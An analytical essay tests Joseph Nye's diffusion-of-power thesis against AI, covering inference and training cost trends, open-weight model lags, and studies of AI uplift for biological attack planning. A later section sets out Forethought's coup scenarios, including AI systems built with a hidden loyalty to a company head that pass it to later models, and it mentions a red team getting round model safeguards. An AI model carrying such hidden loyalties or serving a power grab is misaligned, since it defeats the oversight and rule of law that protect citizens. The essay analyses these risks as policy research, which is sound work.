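# Joseph Nye's diffusion of power thesis and artificial intelligence

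## Nye's argument that power is spreading from states to other actors

Joseph Nye (1937–2025) was an American political scientist at Harvard who coined the term "soft power" and also held posts in the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence community. In *The Future of Power* (2011), he argued that power was moving from West to East as Asian economies grew, and also away from governments, Eastern and Western alike, towards companies, campaign groups, criminals, terrorists and individuals. He called the second shift the diffusion of power, and wrote in the book's preface that it might prove a greater threat than the rise of any rival state. He attributed it to cheap computing and communication. Nye wrote about AI in later years, but the argument predates modern AI, and its examples are websites, satellite pictures and hackers.

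Nye and others had made similar arguments earlier. *Power and Interdependence* (1977), which he wrote with the political scientist Robert Keohane, described countries whose many economic and social ties had made military force less decisive in disputes between them. Susan Strange, a British scholar of the world economy, went further in *The Retreat of the State* (1996), arguing that authority over economic life had already passed from governments to markets, firms and even organised crime. Nye's thesis makes a weaker claim about the state's decline than Strange's, and it gives much more weight to one cause, the falling price of information.

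### Power, and three things that can spread

In *Cyber Power*, an essay drawn from his then-forthcoming book, Nye (2010) defined power as the ability to affect other people to get the outcomes one wants. He added that saying someone "has power" is incomplete without saying over whom and to do what. Hard power works by coercion and payment, and soft power by attraction, persuasion and setting the agenda. Economic sanctions are therefore hard power. Nye complained that people often call them soft in his talk *The Future of Power* (2011) at Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute.

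Nye defines power by outcomes rather than by resources such as armies and money. Herrington (2012), in a review of *The Future of Power*, explains that he does so because resources do not always produce results, and even the best-endowed states often fail to get what they want. That seems right, but defining power by outcomes makes the diffusion thesis harder to prove than it looks. Most of Nye's evidence concerns resources and access, such as who can now send a message, see a picture or crash a website. He less often examines whether those people then got what they wanted from anyone.

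Nye distinguishes power transition, a shift from one state to another, from power diffusion, a shift from states to non-state actors. His example of transition is what he calls the recovery of Asia, which produced more than half of the world's output in 1800 and about 20% in 1900, and which he expected to return to about half this century. Technology diffusion is the spread and use of a technology, which may cause either shift or neither. Nye mentioned it in passing at Chatham House, when someone asked whether the West should regret letting its industries move to China and he replied that technology always diffuses in the long run. In that case, a technology spread and much of the power that went with it passed to another state, so the result was power transition.

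A technology can spread among citizens and still strengthen their government. Facebook helped Egyptian protesters coordinate in 2011, but Nye pointed out that a Syrian security official could hardly find a better way to identify a protester's friends. The number of people who use a technology is therefore very weak evidence of who gained power from it.

### From cheap computing to a crowded stage

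Nye argues that as computing gets cheaper, the barriers to entry fall. More actors can then do what only states could do before, and governments lose some of their control over events.

To support the opening step, Nye writes in both *Cyber Power* and Time's *Power Shifts*, a short version for a general audience, that computing power doubled every 18 months for 30 years and that by the start of the new century it cost a thousandth of what it had in the early 1970s. Doubling every 18 months for 30 years gives twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase, but a thousandfold fall in cost is only about ten halvings, or one every 2.8 years from 1972 to 2000.

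The two figures cannot measure the same thing. If computers had become a million times more powerful while each unit of computing became only a thousand times cheaper, the typical computer would have cost a thousand times more in 2000 than in the early 1970s, when in fact computers got cheaper. My best reading is that one figure is a rule of thumb about chips and the other comes from a broader price series, but Nye does not say.

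Nye also varies the dates he gives for the thousandfold fall in the price of computing power. Some of his texts say it happened from 1970 to 2000, but at Chatham House he said it happened over the last quarter of the twentieth century.

Nye's favourite illustration uses the smaller figure, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing. If car prices had fallen as far, a car would cost five dollars, or five pounds when he spoke in London. That implies a starting price of about $5,000, and after a millionfold fall the same car would cost half a cent. His argument does not depend on which figure is right, because either fall would let in a great many newcomers, but neither figure measures how much power moved.

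Nye (2011) argues in *Understanding Twenty-First Century Power Shifts* that when a price falls so fast, the barriers to entry disappear and others can do what only governments or big corporations did before. In 1970 a person could speak to Moscow, New York and Johannesburg at once, but it was very expensive, and forty years later it was almost free.

Nye's satellite example comes from the late 1970s, when he worked on nuclear non-proliferation in the Carter administration. One of the administration's great secrets was that it could photograph any place on earth at one-metre resolution. Goldsmith and Nye's *The Future of Power* (2011), the text of a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, adds that only the United States and the Soviet Union could do this, and that it cost billions of dollars. By 2011 anyone could see such pictures for free on Google Earth.

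Nye's satellite image example is a good one, but it supports a narrower claim than he draws from it. Viewing the images became free, but building and launching a satellite still costs money, and viewers see only what a company chooses to publish. *Cyber Power* separates the physical layer of the internet, where resources are scarce and some government has jurisdiction, from the informational layer above it, where costs are low and jurisdiction is hard to enforce. The barriers fell mostly in the informational layer, where newcomers gain the use of a system but no control over it.

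Nye names Oxfam among the good new actors and al-Qaeda among the bad. He also names WikiLeaks, which published secret American diplomatic cables and closely fits the mechanism he describes. He told Chatham House that stealing government documents is an old practice, but that carrying off a warehouse of them on a single disc and spreading them around the world at once is new.

September 11 fits this argument less well. Nye liked to say that al-Qaeda killed more Americans in 2001 than Japan did at Pearl Harbor, and he called this the privatisation of war. But the hijackers' weapons were airliners. Cheap computing can help explain how such a network recruits and communicates, which Nye emphasises in *Cyber Power*. He reports there that all twenty-two plots disrupted since 2001 involved explosives or small arms, and that terrorists seemed to find cyber attacks less useful, despite the low barrier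 to entry.

The last step, the loss of control, is the hardest to establish. Nye's main case is Egypt in 2011, where the Obama administration had to put pressure on an army it funded while also appealing to young protesters who had organised online. Leaders in this position have less freedom and less time before they must respond. Yet *Cyber Power* also describes states restricting communications to keep control. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, China cut 19 million people off from text messages, international calls and nearly all of the internet. In February 2010, Iran slowed its network so that protesters could not send out films as they had done months before. In the World Economic Forum's *Is the information revolution transforming power?* (2013), Nye himself warned against "over-learning" the lessons of the Arab revolutions, since politics is more complex than the technology.

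### The three-dimensional chessboard

Nye combined both shifts by describing world politics as a chess game on three boards. The top board is military power among states, where the United States was the only superpower and Nye expected it to remain so for another decade or two. The middle board is economic relations among states, where America, Europe, China, Japan and others balance one another. The bottom board covers whatever crosses borders outside government control, including financial flows, terrorists, cyber criminals, pandemics and climate change. Nye said that power there is "chaotically distributed" and that it makes no sense to call it unipolar or multipolar. He argued that states can cope with these problems only by working with others.

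Jeremy Greenstock, a former British ambassador to the United Nations who chaired the Chatham House event, objected that Nye had left economic power with states and put everyone else on the bottom board. He argued that companies had been shaping the world economy for a century without much help from governments, and that small groups and individuals were now doing so too.

Nye agreed that the role of markets and private actors was "part of this diffusion of power", and gave the example of the oil company Shell, whose annual sales were fifteen times Jamaica's gross domestic product. He also cited rich individuals who can move markets, and drug gangs that challenge the state in Mexico and Central America. But later in the session he said that corporations have enormous economic power but no military power and little of the legitimacy of a well-run government, so overall they are not necessarily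 stronger than governments.

Nye concedes more in this reply than he acknowledged. If firms are players on the middle board, then it is no longer a board of relations among states, and the neat division between states above and everyone else below no longer holds. The Shell comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because sales count everything a company takes in, while gross domestic product counts only the value a country adds. The limit he sets is the stronger part of his answer, because it identifies what a company would need before it could rival a state: force, and a right to rule that people accept.

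### Three kinds of actor in *Cyber Power*

A table in *Cyber Power* gives Nye's fullest account of who gains what. In it, Nye divides the actors in cyberspace into governments, organisations with highly structured networks, and individuals with lightly structured networks, and lists the resources and main weaknesses of each.

| Actor | Power resources | Key vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Development and support of infrastructure, education and intellectual property; legal and physical coercion of people and intermediaries within their borders; size of market and control of access to it, as with the EU, China and the US; bureaucracies, budgets and intelligence agencies for cyber attack and defence; public goods, such as the regulation that commerce needs; a reputation for legitimacy, benignity and competence, which produces soft power | Heavy dependence on complex systems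 that are easy to disrupt; political stability; loss of reputation |
| Organisations and highly structured networks | Large budgets, human resources and economies of scale; flexibility across borders; control of code and product development, and the capacity to generate new applications; brands and reputation | Legal action; theft of intellectual property; disruption of systems; loss of reputation through naming and shaming |
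| Individuals and lightly structured networks | Low cost of entry; virtual anonymity and ease of exit; less exposure to harm than governments and large organisations have | Legal and illegal coercion by governments and organisations, if caught |

The bottom row, for individuals, differs in kind from the others. Governments and companies own things, make rules and build products. Individuals, on Nye's list, can get in cheaply, hide, and lose little, which are advantages for doing damage. His example is the "Love Bug" virus, which a hacker in the Philippines released and which by one estimate caused $15 billion of harm. By Nye's own definition, though, causing harm is not enough to count as power. The hacker would also need to have gotten something he wanted from other people, and Nye doesn't mention anything he got.

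Nye wrote that "power diffusion is not the same as power equalization." A teenager and a government can both do considerable damage online. But while anyone can rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, for a few hundred dollars and take down a poorly defended website, breaking into a defence communications system takes a large intelligence agency. States remain the strongest actors throughout his work, though they face more players and find world politics harder to manage. He dismissed the prediction that states would fade away as fanciful.

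Google's dispute with China is an example of conflict between actors in the top two rows of the table. Early in 2010, after intrusions aimed at its source code and the email accounts of Chinese activists, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. It valued its reputation for security more than a search market that a Chinese rival, Baidu, already led. China lost some soft power because of the announcement, and the American government became involved. In March Google closed its search service inside China, and Beijing restated that Chinese law came first. When a questioner at the American Academy suggested that Google had taken on China in a way Washington could not, Nye replied that the Chinese government had done better (Goldsmith and Nye).

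Google and the lone hacker both count as non-state actors in Nye's scheme, so a shift of power from two hundred governments to a handful of giant companies would be diffusion in his sense, even though it left power in fewer hands. He noted that some corporations already had greater resources than many governments. Diffusion in this sense depends on how much power non-state actors hold relative to states, regardless of how evenly they share it among themselves.

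### Hackers who work for states

Before AI entered the discussion, the main criticism of the thesis concerned the bottom row. Many of the hackers who seemed to be taking power from states were working for a state or had its permission. *Cyber Mercenaries* (Maurer, 2018) studies these proxies, non-state actors that a government uses against others or allows to attack them, and arranges them by how tightly the government controls them. American contractors are tightly controlled, Iranian and Syrian hackers are loosely controlled, and those in the former Soviet Union are largely uncontrolled. In China, government control tightened over two decades.

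States have used hackers from outside government for as long as cyber conflict has existed. Maurer traces the practice to 1986, when German hackers searched thousands of American computer files and sold what they found to the KGB, the Soviet security agency. Maurer (2019), in *Cyberspace and International Relations*, adds later cases. Two Russian intelligence officers used a 29-year-old Russian criminal and a 22-year-old Canadian to breach Yahoo, in what was then the largest data theft on record. Iran's Revolutionary Guard was running a weak campaign against American banks until four Iranians in their mid-twenties joined and made it a serious threat. Cheap tools and skilled individuals mattered in these cases, but the power they produced went to a state.

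Nye knew that some governments use or tolerate private hackers and criminals. In *Cyber Power*, he writes that the Russian government seems to have abetted the "patriotic hackers" who attacked Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 while keeping its deniability. He also quotes the view that criminal groups are "natural allies" for states that want extra capacity without the blame. He notes that governments tolerated pirates and chartered privateers until the Declaration of Paris in 1856, and that some now take a similar attitude to crime on the internet.

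Nye did not carry these observations into his table, which leaves proxies out of the resources of governments. The only weakness he lists for individuals is coercion if caught, and he cites an official American estimate from 2006 that only 5% of cyber criminals were ever caught. But if a hacker's own government knows who he is, it largely decides whether he gets caught. His anonymity and easy exit, two of the advantages in the table's bottom row, therefore depend partly on the state, which can withdraw them.

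The criticism corrects the thesis more than it refutes it. Maurer himself thinks the internet has moved power towards non-state actors by letting them cause effects on the far side of the world without going there, which he calls a diffusion of reach. Some of them plainly act on their own. In 1998, as American troops were deploying against Iraq, two teenagers in California and a hacker in Israel broke into the Pentagon's computers. Suspicion first fell on Baghdad, and the president received a briefing.

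Nye came to much the same position. Endorsing Maurer's book, he wrote that non-state actors "form a complex set of alliances and arrangements with governments", with some tightly controlled and others almost independent. Government control can also weaken. *Cyber Power* quotes a report that Russian criminals had begun to attack targets in Russia, and that the authorities were losing patience with them.

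## The theoretical case that AI spreads power, and the case that it concentrates it

Nye became less sure that computing spreads power more than it concentrates it. Nye (2014), in *The Information Revolution and Soft Power*, recalled that people in the mid-twentieth century expected computers to bring the central control of George Orwell's novel *1984*. He argued that this had not happened because computing became cheap and computers shrank to the size of phones, so that "their decentralizing effects have outweighed their centralizing effects." His 2018 Project Syndicate column, *Our Infant Information Revolution*, repeated the passage almost word for word, except that the decentralising effects had now only "complemented" the centralising ones.

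"Outweighed" implies a net direction, while "complemented" does not. Nye also dropped a line from 2014 about a diffusion of power away from governments, and wrote instead that non-state actors could use the power of information as well as governments. Several of his new examples favoured those conducting surveillance. Billions of people carry a phone that reveals their location as it searches for cell towers ("We have put Big Brother in our pockets"), and China was combining surveillance with social credit rankings that would restrict travel. Yet he still concluded that governments remain the strongest actors on a more crowded stage. He ended by writing that AI was "accelerating all of these processes", but some of those processes spread power and others concentrate it, which leaves the net effect largely unclear.

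Nye's 2024 column for the Oman Observer, *Artificial intelligence and national security*, applied the old argument about barriers to entry to AI. He wrote that AI makes it cheaper and easier for terrorists and other "misfits" to do harm. He quoted an estimate from RAND, an American research institute, that recreating a virus similar to smallpox can cost as little as $100,000, while developing a vaccine can cost over $1 billion. But the quoted sentence does not mention AI, so it does not show how much AI has lowered the barrier.

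In the same column, Nye names data, engineers and computing power as the key resources for AI, and reports that China was a year or two behind the United States, mostly because it lacked advanced chips. AI can be cheap enough for a terrorist to use even if it is too expensive for China to keep up, because using a model costs far less than building one. But Nye never separates the two costs or asks which of them determines who gains power.

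### Two cost curves

The price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen much faster than the price of computing did in Nye's account. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

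The best available models have not become cheaper in the same way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that prices for flagship models showed almost no steady trend. Models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores has required more expensive models.

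Building a frontier model keeps getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train one has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chips are still getting cheaper, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing five by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the growth in cost. The fall in computing prices that Nye describes therefore continues, but developers are increasing their use of compute faster than its price falls.

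| Cost | Change per year | Time for a thousandfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, early 1970s to 2000 (Nye) | Falls about 1.3-fold | About 28 years |
| Using a model of fixed ability (Epoch AI) | Falls 5- to 10-fold | 3 to 4.3 years |
| Training a frontier model (Epoch AI) | Rises 3.5-fold | 5.5 years, upwards |

In terms of Nye's car analogy, a $5,000 car would sell for $5 after three years at the faster rate, while the cost of developing the next leading AI model would have risen more than fortyfold. These are extrapolations, and the rise in training costs is especially uncertain. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch's own database to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date, and finds only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about a doubling each year, whereas 3.5-fold annual growth would have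 produced a rise of more than sixtyfold. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models.

The final training run is also only part of the cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, including experiments as well as the training runs for released models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Universities cannot afford to spend this much. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in the Stanford index, 87 came from companies alone and one came from universities alone.

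Falling costs spread the use of AI, as Nye's thesis predicts, but the rising cost of building the best models concentrates control over them. Similarly, the public gained access to satellite images but not control of the satellites. An important difference is that a company can give away an AI model itself.

### How ability leaves the frontier

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. When a developer publishes that file, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

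Distillation is a second way for AI ability to spread. A developer has a strong model work through many problems, collects its answers and, where possible, its written reasoning, and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model gains much of the same ability without having to discover it independently. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that below some size a model probably cannot be a good general agent regardless of training.

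Open-weight models trail the frontier by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match earlier frontier scores, and on 3 December 2026 put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a broader index of ability, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in computer hacking and defence, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year, according to a 2025 finding included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

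The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, according to Stanford HAI's index. Under the usual chess formula, that means voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time, up from 51%. These rates are more informative than the index's figure of about 3% for the gap, because a percentage of a chess-style rating means little.

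A steady lag can also hide a change in what the trailing models are useful for. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging several years of models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is specific to its era. They argue that nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, whereas the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on.

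These figures compare only publicly available models. Developers run new models internally for months before release, so outsiders are further behind the best systems than the published lags suggest. The supply of new open models also depends on a few companies being able to afford to train them and willing to give them away, and on governments allowing it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A company that stops releasing open models cannot recall its old ones, but outsiders would need another source for new ones.

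### The case for diffusion

The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives reasons to expect AI to spread even if its developers do not share it willingly. His 2020 essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* classes AI with the steam engine and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy. Many companies and universities work on such a technology at once, and he finds that technologies with commercial origins usually spread faster than those from secret military research. Rivals also learn something from seeing that a task is possible, even if they do not know how the first developer did it. Universities around the world are training new AI researchers, and spies can steal knowledge of a rival's algorithms. He therefore expects the advantage of moving first to be small in most uses of AI.

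Horowitz writes mostly about states and their militaries. If he is right, a second-rank power can copy a leading one, which is technology diffusion and perhaps power transition. That is not by itself power diffusion in Nye's sense, because governments as a group need not lose power to non-state actors. Horowitz also says that the compute needed for training could slow the spread of AI, though in 2020 he thought its falling relative cost would ease the problem. He argues that specialised military systems would be harder to copy, and that a general AI that could work across many fields and write other algorithms would give its first owner a substantial advantage.

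Horowitz's history of the aircraft carrier shows why access to a technology is not enough to gain power from it. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to spot targets for its battleships, because it was the best in the world at fighting with them. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a moving airfield, and the Americans reorganised their fleet around it. Horowitz concludes that established actors tend to gain when a new tool helps them do the same things better, and risk losing when it requires them to reorganise. AI could do either. A ministry that uses it to process the same forms faster keeps its position, but an air force whose pilots resist cheap drone swarms may lose ground to rivals that adopt them.

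Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, comes closer to Nye's thesis because he compares individuals with organisations. In *Power to the people* (April 2025), he wrote that electricity, computers and the internet reached governments or armies first, then companies, then individuals, and that language models reversed this order. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and the models cost little or nothing to use.

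His explanation is that the models had passable knowledge of almost everything and deep, reliable knowledge of little. A company already employs lawyers, programmers and analysts, so such a model makes it only somewhat better at things it can already do, but it lets a person who is expert in one field at most write an app or work through a legal document. Organisations also change slowly, because they have old systems to connect, rules to follow and more to lose from a mistake.

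Karpathy wrote that in 2025 Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else, but that "the moment money can buy dramatically better ChatGPT, things change." Longer training and longer reasoning would widen the gap between cheap and expensive models, and distillation would narrow it. Du's figures for flagship prices suggest that money could already buy a better model by early 2026. The models have also become less shallow. According to Mozilla's report, the leading closed models can handle tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours, which makes them much more useful to an organisation with long, complicated work to hand over.

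Even in 2025, Karpathy's evidence showed more clearly that people benefited from AI than that they gained power. Someone who can now read her own lease is better off and may win an argument with her landlord, but she may gain very little over him if he has a better model, or the same model and a lawyer. This is the most serious difficulty for the diffusion case, because Nye defines power as power over other people, and they may have AI too. A four-month lag matters little for a task of fixed difficulty, because the ability arrives soon enough. But someone competing against the holder of a newer model can improve every month and still lose. The diffusion argument therefore works best where an attacker needs only to reach a fixed threshold, as with Nye's virus, and less well where people compete directly.

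### The case for concentration

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that computing first spread power and then began to concentrate it. In "Can Democracy Survive AI?", a 2025 column in the Nepali Times, he returns to his "J-curve", a graph of countries' stability against their openness. Closed dictatorships are fairly stable, mature democracies are more stable, and countries in between are the least stable. The early internet gave citizens information and favoured open systems. Bremmer argues that a data revolution followed, in which network effects, surveillance and algorithms that steer behaviour gave power to whoever held the largest datasets. He expects AI to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile at first. Later, as a few actors gain control of the best models, the curve could reverse, making closed systems more stable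 than open ones.

Bremmer's mechanism depends heavily on data, but Horowitz argues that extra data brings diminishing returns and that having the right data matters more than having the most. A huge population, for example, does not help a government train an algorithm for managing a battlefield. Horowitz makes an exception for domestic surveillance, where more data could matter, and that is the use Bremmer fears most. Horowitz's objection therefore weakens the claim that data-rich states will dominate AI in general, but not the claim that AI helps them control their own citizens.

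The column's political examples are harder to assess. Bremmer links the data revolution to the reversal of the Arab Spring and to the decline of press and judicial freedom in Hungary and Turkey. Armies, ruling parties and compliant judges played a large part in those events, and he does not separate their influence from technology's.

Bremmer sees one way out, in which decentralised open models end up ahead. He points to engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building a civic model on top of DeepSeek's. He notes the irony that the base model comes from authoritarian China, and concedes that open models could also lower the barrier for malicious users. In 2025 he thought closed models had the momentum. That judgement is less secure now, because open models have since been measured as staying within months of closed ones, though they have not overtaken them.

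*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by three researchers at Forethought, a British institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues more radically that if AI could replace the people a ruler depends on, it would remove a limit on the ruler's power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and the possibility that any of them will refuse limits what the ruler can do.

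Forethought describes three ways this could lead to a coup. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him alone. The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty to himself, have them pass that loyalty on to the next generation of systems, and wait until the army had adopted them. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning and hacking. The plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

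Nye's categories don't fit these cases well. When a president replaces disobedient generals with machines that follow orders, no other state gains power, so there is no power transition, and no non-state actor gains power, so there is no power diffusion. Power shifts only within the government, which Nye's table treats as a single actor. The table lists bureaucracies among a government's resources, but Forethought argues that they also act as a check on the person at the top. When the head of a company prepares a coup, a non-state actor is gaining power at the state's expense, which is diffusion by Nye's definition. Once he succeeds, however, he controls the state and almost nobody else has any power. A small group can therefore gain enormous power from cheap and capable AI without power spreading more widely.

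Forethought says that all three routes require AI far more capable than existed in April 2025. The first two also require governments and armies to adopt it widely, and replacing soldiers completely would also take good robots. The third requires exclusive access, and Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same abilities, rival groups could keep each other in check. Forethought expects access to narrow because frontier AI, like a natural monopoly, has huge upfront costs and low costs for each additional customer.

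No monopoly has appeared so far. OpenAI's best model led Google's by about 200 points on Arena in early 2023, but by March 2026 fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies, according to Stanford HAI. Open models are only months behind them, so nobody seems to have the lead that the third route requires, at least among released models. Forethought argues that once AI can do AI research by itself, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap. Past lags can't rule that out, because people still did much of the research during nearly all of them.

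Wide access to AI does much less to block the first route. A ruler who wants an obedient army only needs AI good enough to replace the people who might refuse him, even if better models exist. Once models reach that level, he could retrain a year-old open-weight model to follow his orders. His citizens could download the same model, but they would not have his weapons or his police. Cheap AI and open weights could then make repression easier, just as they make an attack easier for Nye's terrorist. Forethought's proposed safeguards against this route therefore concern who may command the AI: systems that follow the law over a leader's wishes, several independent suppliers for the military, and a rule that no single person may direct enough of the military's AI to stage a coup.

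## Experiments and incident records on small groups and individuals using AI

In *Democratizing Harm* (2021), a Brookings Institution paper, the political scientist Sarah Kreps made an early forecast of what small actors would do with AI. She argued that AI would spread much more easily than nuclear weapons, which only a wealthy and capable state can build, because companies develop AI for ordinary customers and some of it is open source. She expected terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers to use it for drone attacks, cyberattacks and disinformation.

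Her evidence was stronger on drones than on AI. She cited 440 cases in which non-state actors attacked with armed drones, 433 of them in the Middle East and North Africa. But a person can fly a cheap drone without any AI, and her most advanced example of an AI weapon belonged to a state. It was the remote-controlled gun that Israel appears to have used to kill the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020. Researchers have since run the most careful experiments in biology, which was not on her list.

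### Trials of planning and written work

These experiments measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. After seven weeks, experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

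The RAND experiment had so few teams that it could detect only differences of about one point or more. One of the models also refused many questions, so its users went back to searching the web. An extra team skilled at getting round safeguards wrote the highest-scoring plan, but its members got their biology mainly from published papers. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating the findings as conclusive.

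A year later RAND published a nearly opposite view. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The two publications address different questions. A model may give good guidance that is no better than what a determined person could find elsewhere, and only a study with a comparison group can show whether it is better.

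Newer models greatly help novices with computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult written and coding problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. With AI they were 4.16 times more accurate than with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was not fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

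Planning an attack requires much more than answering questions. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people with little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model from the start, some had only web search, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over web search only for radiological attacks.

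The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes the most recent and least informative trial. A small group of novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either a new model called Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was a large outlier. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI. Comparing the two models can show whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from Kimi, but not whether either one helps novices.

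### From the page to the laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from that summer on whether such knowledge would help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet only or the internet plus leading models without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

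Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through most procedures, and a later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

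Part of the gap between results on written tests and in the laboratory comes from the person using the model. Benchmark questions are well written, but a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and participants using AI requested the right materials no more often than those without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it shows physical technique. Even on written tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

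The laboratory trial was too small to rule out an important effect from AI. The statistical range for completing the core tasks runs up to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17% instead of 6.6%. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models what a gain of roughly that size could do. If AI let another 10 in every 100 science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The trial's participants and tasks were different from those in the model.

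Forecasters expect danger to rise less than laboratory skill. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. The review still relied on the 153-person trial for laboratory evidence, although the models in that trial were by then more than a year old.

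### Where the $100,000 virus comes from

In the 2024 RAND report, Mouton and colleagues describe the $100,000 that Nye quotes in his Oman Observer column as the marginal cost "for a university laboratory". Nye's quotation, which may come from an earlier version of the report, does not include those words. The report's footnote points to a Canadian team led by the microbiologist David Evans, which by 2016 had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not threaten people.

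The $100,000 was roughly what the team paid a commercial firm for pieces of DNA, according to KPBS (2018), a Californian public broadcaster. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* gives the cost as $100,000 "plus labor". A professor of medical microbiology and his colleagues, who already had a laboratory, supplied the labour. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judged that such work would remain technically challenging even after the team published its results. According to The Spokesman-Review, Evans said that it "isn't trivially easy" and that a scientist who tried to order smallpox genes would probably get a call from the FBI.

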